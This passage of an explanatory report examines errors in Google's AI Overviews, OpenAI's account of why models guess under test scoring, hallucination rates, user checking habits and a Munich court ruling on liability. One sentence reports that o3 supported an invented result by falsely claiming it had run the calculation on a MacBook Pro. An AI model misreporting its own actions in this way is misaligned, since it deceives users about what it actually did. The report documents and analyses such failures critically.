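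The first assumption is false. Pew Research Center found summaries on 18% of the searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. For July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives figures of 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, two companies that sell data on web traffic and search. The table keeps the 9% error rate and changes only the share of searches with a summary.

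| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Summaries per hour | Wrong answers per hour at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (assumed) | 571 million | 51 million |
| 48% (Semrush, July 2026) | 274 million | 25 million |
| 43% (Similarweb, July 2026) | 245 million | 22 million |
| 18% (Pew Research Center, March 2025) | 103 million | 9 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026) | 78 million | 7 million |

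The Pew figure is old, and the lowest figure comes from trending searches, few of which were questions. That matters because Xu and colleagues got a summary for 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other searches. "Tens of millions" is still correct with the two July figures, which are the most recent, but the estimate is less than half the original.

The 9% error rate is harder to correct, because no one outside Google knows how often ordinary summaries are wrong. Even if only 1% were wrong, the Similarweb share would mean about 2.5 million wrong answers an hour. Most would be harmless, like a museum's opening date that is off by a year.

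### Why a model guesses

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of a research paper by Adam Kalai and others, traces false answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns from text that isn't labeled true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If the birthday appears only once or twice in the training text, the model may learn how birthdays are written without learning the correct date.

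Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess averages −0.6 points (0.2 minus 0.8), and guessing is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. OpenAI wants developers to change the scoring of the main tests in this way, because those tests would still reward guessing if developers only added a few special tests for honesty.

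Two of the company's own small models show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, without the help of a search engine, they did as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than the newer model, but with a one-point penalty for each error it would score minus 51 per hundred questions, against minus 4 for the newer model. Al-Sibai quoted this post in the GPT-5 article but wrote that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not trained its models to admit when they don't know an answer. The post's table shows the newer model doing so on more than half the questions.

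In May 2024, Pichai called hallucination an "inherent feature" of large language models and "still an unsolved problem", according to Futurism, though he also said that Google's measures of factuality were improving every year. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can always decline to answer. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model that answers every question will sometimes be wrong when it can't find the answer, and a model that can decline may avoid many of those errors but will be less useful.

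A chatbot that declined half of all questions would be much less useful. Google can abstain more easily by leaving out the AI Overview and showing the ordinary links, which it says it does when it lacks high confidence in the answer. But summaries appeared for 96.4% of the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues submitted, which suggests that Google either had high confidence in nearly all of those answers or sets a low threshold for showing a summary.

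OpenAI's explanation also accounts for only some of the errors in AI Overviews. It fits invented claims, such as the cats on the moon. But the glue answer came from a page Google had retrieved, and the answer that missed Yo-Yo Ma's induction came from misreading another, so better scoring of guesses would not necessarily have prevented either.

### Older and newer models

OpenAI's models have not become steadily more accurate. In April 2025, its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, its in-house test of facts about people, and o4-mini to 48%. Futurism reported that o3's rate was roughly double that of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and that the company couldn't fully explain the rise. The research group Transluce found that o3 would support an invented result with a false claim that it had run the calculation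 on a MacBook Pro.

These figures are now out of date, and the ones for 2026 come from other tests. In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time when it worked alone, according to The Star. Google said that AI Overviews is more accurate because it consults the search engine first, and the 9% error rate in Oumi's test is consistent with that. But the 28% is not comparable with o3's 33%, because changing the questions can affect the error rate more than changing the model does. For example, o4-mini failed on 48% of PersonQA and 75% of SimpleQA.

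### Do people check the links?

Google tells users in fine print below each AI Overview to double-check the response, but few seem to do so. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

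Some of that gap could come from the type of question, since AI Overviews may appear more often when a short answer is enough. A randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, avoids this problem. In that experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%, but users reported no greater satisfaction.

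Confident wording probably makes people less likely to check an answer. In an experiment that Sap described to Ortiz, participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. When those words expressed certainty, nearly 90% relied on the reply, and when they expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves. People who do click the links may still not learn much, because many correct answers in Oumi's test had links that didn't fully support them.

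### The Munich ruling

Google used the same defense in court and lost. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction over AI Overviews that had falsely tied two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), one summary opened with "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices." The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

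German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect participant in what it links to. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable if search engines had to check every page in advance. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It reasoned that the summaries make new statements in Google's own words, that only Google controls the system, and that people can use the internet well without them.

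Google argued that users could check the sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It compared the summaries to newspaper teasers, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the article. It also said that if Google were right, the feature would be much less valuable, since few people would want a summary that everyone knew to be unreliable. And if Google were not liable, the publishers would have no one they could effectively sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claims.

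The ruling protects people and companies that an AI Overview defames. It would do little for a patient who gets bad advice about a blood test, because the case concerned the publishers' rights against false statements about themselves. The ruling is also not final, and in June *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions about AI-written statements under other German laws, according to Vetrugno, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.
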